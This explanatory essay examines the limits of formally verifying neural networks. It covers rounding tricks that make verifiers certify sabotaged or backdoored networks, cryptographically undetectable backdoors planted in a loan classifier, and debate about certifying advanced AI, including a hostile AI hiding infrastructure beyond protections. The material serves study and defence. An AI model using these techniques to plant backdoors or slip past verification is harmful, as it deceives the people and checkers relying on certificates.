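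Interpretability researchers often replace part of a language model with a simpler network in which few neurons are active at a time, and use the replacement to explain the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the error of such replacements in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For a given layer, they prove that no output of the replacement differs from the corresponding original output by more than some amount δ when synonyms replace the words of a sentence.

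For one type of replacement in layer 1, the typical δ was below 1, about as much as swapping in synonyms changed the model's own internal values. The gap grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so the solver's loose bounds don't explain the growth. Retraining a layer-6 replacement with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff report that solvers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole of GPT-2, so they build the region for each layer from internal values that reworded sentences produced. A new combination of synonyms could lead to values outside that region. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether findings about attention heads hold throughout a small neighbourhood of an input, but only for the first two layers of GPT-2 and one layer of a larger version, using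 at most five text samples.

Proofs about whole transformers exist only for models much smaller than GPT-2. Gross and colleagues' accuracy bounds cover whole transformers that only pick the largest of four numbers. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. GPT-2 has more than 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger of these vision transformers.

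GPT-2 is slightly smaller than VGGNet16, so size isn't the only obstacle to certifying it. A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but attention multiplies computed values together and uses exponentials, so no finite number of splits makes it linear. Solvers can still enclose attention between linear bounds, but the gaps between these bounds grow from layer to layer. The certificates that Isac and colleagues designed in 2022 cover only functions made of linear pieces, so even if a solver reached a verdict on GPT-2, certifying it would require a new kind of proof.

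Some properties one might want to prove are false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed 21% of the time.

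## How can a valid certificate still mislead?

When a checker accepts a certificate, it confirms a statement about a mathematical function. But the recipient relies on a computer that approximates this function, on real-world inputs, and on someone's formula for "safe". If any of these differs from what the proof assumes, a correct proof may not protect the recipient.

### Rounding in the deployed network

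Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each step when they run the networks. In the common 64-bit format, a computer that evaluates 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gets 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰ after rounding. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 2020.

A dishonest supplier could sabotage the toy network by adding this term to its output:

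0.3·(1 − (2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴))

In exact arithmetic the term is 0, so y is still always 0. Even a checker that uses exact fractions will therefore rightly accept a proof that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. But a computer that works from left to right loses the 1 inside the inner brackets, which makes the term 0.3, and every permitted input then violates the property. A computer that cancels the large numbers first gets 0, so tests on that computer would not reveal the problem.

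Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used the same kind of arithmetic against MIPVerify, a solver that turns questions about networks into optimisation problems. Their network violated the property, but the solver's rounding hid the violation. They then attached this network to a classifier of handwritten digits as a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets an attacker control the output. The combined network passed verification just as the original classifier had, but making the top left pixel slightly brighter triggered whatever behaviour the attacker had chosen. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, though Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible. An exact checker would also have stopped it, because the statement was false in exact arithmetic, but would not stop the sabotaged toy network, whose certificate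 is valid.

Rounding can also produce false guarantees for networks that nobody has sabotaged. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed images until MIPVerify could only just prove the classification robust, then searched for a nearby image that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images with five common ways of running the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method for graphics processors, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because they used images at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, these figures don't show how often an ordinary image gets a false guarantee. CROWN, which uses looser bounds, did not certify any of the dimmed images, but it did give false guarantees for a network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves.

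MIPVerify rounds too, so these experiments don't separate the solver's errors from the network's. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) separates the two by testing a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant to turn a margin into a safe radius, as described earlier. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search found no false certificates for test images at the standard radii. False certificates existed for specially constructed images, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

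Murray got different results by altering the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. This hardly affects the exact result but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was right on 98.33% of test images, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and at least 24 of those approvals were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, 7.9% of approvals were false. An honest developer can probably ignore rounding at these radii, but a recipient who doesn't trust the supplier has to account for it.

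Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere within the radius and require a correspondingly larger margin. If the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the radius is 1, the margin normally has to exceed 2. If rounding can shift any computed margin by up to 0.01, the margin has to exceed 2.02, because the margins of the original and the altered image could both be off. The new check takes only milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false. It rejected few valid certificates, except for the colour photographs. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the experiments used separate Python code without one.

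Proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 is unsafe because, as Jia and Rinard point out, nothing guarantees that the error is that small. They recommend that solver developers state which ways of running a network their results cover, or that network developers avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic. The first is hard to do at present. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX, the standard file format for verification, doesn't specify the order of additions, and that the software running a network may use different algorithms from one run to the next.

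### Is the deployed network the one in the proof?

Solvers usually analyse a copy of the network converted to ONNX. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, this conversion is largely manual and unverified, yet most publications assume that a guarantee about the copy also holds for the original. The software that runs the network may also merge layers to save time. Retraining the network with the same procedure doesn't reproduce it either. One group that repeated a training run on different platforms found accuracy differences of 2.9%.

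Developers also change networks on purpose, by quantising, fine-tuning or updating them. As the toy network showed, a certificate may or may not still hold after such a change, so the recipient has to run the checker again on the new weights.

A recipient who has the weights can confirm that the certificate and the deployed system refer to the same file by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each. If the weights are secret, a cryptographic commitment serves this purpose. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the computer runs the file the way the proof assumes.

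Even when a proof is correct and covers the right weights, a mistake in the surrounding software can make the system unsafe. Consider a network that controls a car's brakes and expects the gap to the car in front, from 0 to 100 metres, scaled to a number from −1 to 1, so that 50 metres becomes 0. If a programmer sets up the conversion for a range of 0 to 40 metres instead, a gap of 20 metres becomes 0, and the car brakes as if it had 50 metres to spare.

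To prevent such mistakes, Komendantskaya divides a full safety proof into three steps. The first proves a property of the network. The second shows that this property implies the intended one once the conversions of inputs and outputs are included, and the third shows that the whole program is then safe. Solvers like Marabou and α,β-CROWN handle only the first step. Vehicle, a specification language, lets users state the intended property in real units along with the conversions. It then translates the network property for Marabou and the rest for Agda, a language for writing proofs.

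### A proof of the wrong statement

For an image classifier, a certificate usually guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within a small distance of a given image, whether or not that class is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a robustness certificate guarantees the same mistake for every image within that distance. Developers can leave misclassified test images out of their statistics, but they can't do the same for new images from a car on the road, because nobody has the correct labels.

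"Nearby" can also mean something different from what the recipient expects. If a handwritten 1 is a white stroke on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels completely. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is a distance of √40, or about 6.3. The standard radius for the digit classifier in Murray's experiments was 0.3, so a certificate at that radius doesn't cover a shift that most people would hardly notice.

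Simple specification errors can be just as serious. Solvers search for violations, so in VNN-LIB, the standard query language, the user has to negate the property by hand. To prove that two outputs both stay below 5, the user must ask whether the first or the second can reach 5. Someone who writes "and" instead of "or" asks only whether both can reach 5 at once. The solver may then correctly answer UNSAT, with a valid certificate, even though the first output alone can reach 9.

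Such a slip is easy to miss because, as Cordeiro and colleagues report, one line of mathematics can turn into a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Vehicle and a similar platform, CAISAR, generate VNN-LIB queries from a short, readable specification. But VNN-LIB had no formally defined meaning when Cordeiro and colleagues wrote in 2025, so nobody could prove that a translation into it was correct.

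For a general-purpose AI model, it is hard to find any formula that captures safety. In the standard form, which requires N(x) to lie in S for every x in X, S would have to be the set of harmless outputs. But whether a text does harm depends on who reads it, what they do with it and what else they know. A developer could prove that a model never produces any sentence on a banned list, but a paraphrase would convey the same information. A second neural network could classify outputs as harmful or harmless, but the proof would then show only that this network classifies the model's outputs as harmless.

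A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay, gives an example from ordinary software. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time, because this concerns only the program's own behaviour. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet would require a description of every system the program might affect and every way each could go wrong.

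### Inputs that no proof covers

The set of inputs, X, is also hard to write down. No formula defines the images a camera will capture in use. Specifications therefore usually approximate X with small regions around known examples, often the training data, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. A proof for those regions doesn't cover the inputs between them. Almost any newly written digit will fall outside all of these regions, as the shifted stroke shows.

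Certificates for test images still provide statistical evidence about new images. If 95% of a large random sample passes the check, about 95% of new images from the same source should pass too. This reasoning fails if someone moves the camera or an attacker chooses the images.

One remedy is to check every input as it arrives. This is practical with Murray's method, which takes milliseconds, but not with a solver that may need minutes. A specification can more easily cover the possible inputs to a controller that takes only a few measurements. An ACAS Xu network takes five, so a specification can include every value in the relevant ranges.

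### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a backdoor can be impossible to detect in any reasonable time.

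One way to build a backdoor into any classifier uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The company builds a signature check into the classifier, which treats part of each application as a possible signature and changes its decision if the signature is valid. The bank can't discover the backdoor by testing applications, because it would have to forge a signature. If it examines the weights, it may notice the signature check, but it can't find an application that triggers the backdoor.

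If a classifier is robust except for its backdoor, a solver can't determine whether it is robust. Finding a counterexample would require forging a signature, and a certificate of robustness would be false. A sound solver will therefore run out of time, as solvers also do on many networks without a backdoor.

The second construction remains hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are set randomly and never trained. The company replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. In one version, each hidden neuron computes a cosine, and adding the secret key to the input reverses the sign of every cosine. Suppose two neurons have the values 0.8 and −0.3 and output weights of 1 and 2. Their weighted sum is 0.2, and a positive sum means "refuse". With the key added,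 the values become −0.8 and 0.3 and the sum becomes −0.2, so the bank approves the loan. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) that is believed to be infeasible. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of this problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. A sound solver can't certify a backdoored network, because the network isn't robust. If a solver that is both sound and fast regularly certified networks trained the same way but without backdoors, we could use its answers to detect backdoors. So where backdoors are undetectable, the solver must also fail to certify nearly all of the networks without them.

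Backdoors can make certificates impossible to obtain, but they can't make a valid one false. If a checker accepts a proof that no change to an application within a certain distance affects the decision, then no backdoor can affect the decision within that distance, however well hidden it is. A backdoor triggered by a larger change can still affect the decision.

The cosine construction is also a weaker obstacle than it first appears. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), who hide a different kind of backdoor in a class of deeper networks, point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can do better against the cosine construction than one who uses it. Networks of this type without a backdoor must be about as easy to attack, or the difference would expose the backdoor. They therefore have little robustness to certify.

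The company in the second construction tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could supply these itself and demand proof that the company followed the agreed training method. This doesn't help if the bank also relies on the company to choose the method. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

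The smoothing method described earlier adds random noise to inputs, which can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is large compared with the change that triggers it. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt a network's answers for the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. Smoothing would then correctly certify that the answer stays the same within some radius of that input, even though the attacker chose the answer.

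Their own defence removes backdoors without looking for them. Their example is an addition program that gives wrong answers for some inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 18, and asks the program for 37 + 18, 45 − 18 and the sum of the two results. Corrupting only the answer to 37 + 45 therefore has no effect, and repeating the calculation with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The method works because addition has a simple structure. The proofs for machine learning likewise hold only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, which is unrealistic for recognising photographs.

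Attackers who can only corrupt the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. However, the defender must first obtain those examples, and the result concerns recovering a backdoor's rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

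### Can anyone certify an advanced AI system?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes certifying AI systems using three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The UK research agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach. An ARIA grant also supported Komendantskaya's work on proof-carrying code for neural networks.

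Harm depends on more than a system's output, and the world model is meant to account for the other factors. With a good enough model, the specification could refer directly to consequences, such as people being injured. But any guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Suppose a proof shows that, according to the model, the chance of a disaster is less than one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The recipient can then conclude only that the chance of a disaster is below about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower this bound.

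Dickson argues that nobody can build such a model, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Dickson adds that, even with complete rules, it would be very difficult to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology. It argues that such guarantees would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

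Steve Omohundro, who has argued for provably safe AI alongside the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience. He added that engineers already have formal models and design rules for their fields, and that people don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems with verification in mind.

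Other commenters disputed how much the laws of physics help. One argued that a perfect calculation from these laws would give the correct freezing point of water. Another replied that nobody can carry out that calculation, and that scientists get from one level of description to the next using approximations suited to each problem and guided by experiments. Both can be right, but a verifier has to be able to use the world model, so exact laws are little help if nobody can calculate their consequences for a cell or a city.

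Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and reported that several experts thought it would match a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. This weakens the old objection that formal verification takes too much expert labour. It does less to answer Dickson's objection, because a proof establishes only what follows from a model, and checking whether the model fits the world requires observation. AI may also speed up the work of fitting models to the world, but the recipient would then need evidence that the resulting model was accurate.

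When a commenter asked whether one could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. For example, people would prove that a chip cannot leak its cryptographic keys to a specified class of attackers. An untrusted AI could also design software or hardware and supply a proof that the design meets its specification. A trusted checker would test the proof before anyone used the design. This is essentially proof-carrying code with an AI as the supplier, and it requires a model of only the design and its attackers.

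The commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, where none of these protections would apply. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and suggested that networks of sensors with provable privacy guarantees might one day make treaties against such systems possible.

*Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes a way to avoid verifying a neural network. An automated method extracts the algorithm that a trained network has learned, writes it as Python code, and proves the code correct with the verification tool Dafny. In the example, the network had learned to add numbers, and the proof covered all numbers, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition, which most tasks given to general-purpose models lack.

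The same speaker proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the law already does with drugs. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that developers who built only such tools, and not generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. A legal requirement on all developers could reduce that disadvantage, but regulators would still have to decide which world model the bounds should refer to. Drug regulators can base their bounds on trials in patients, so they don't need a complete model of the human body.
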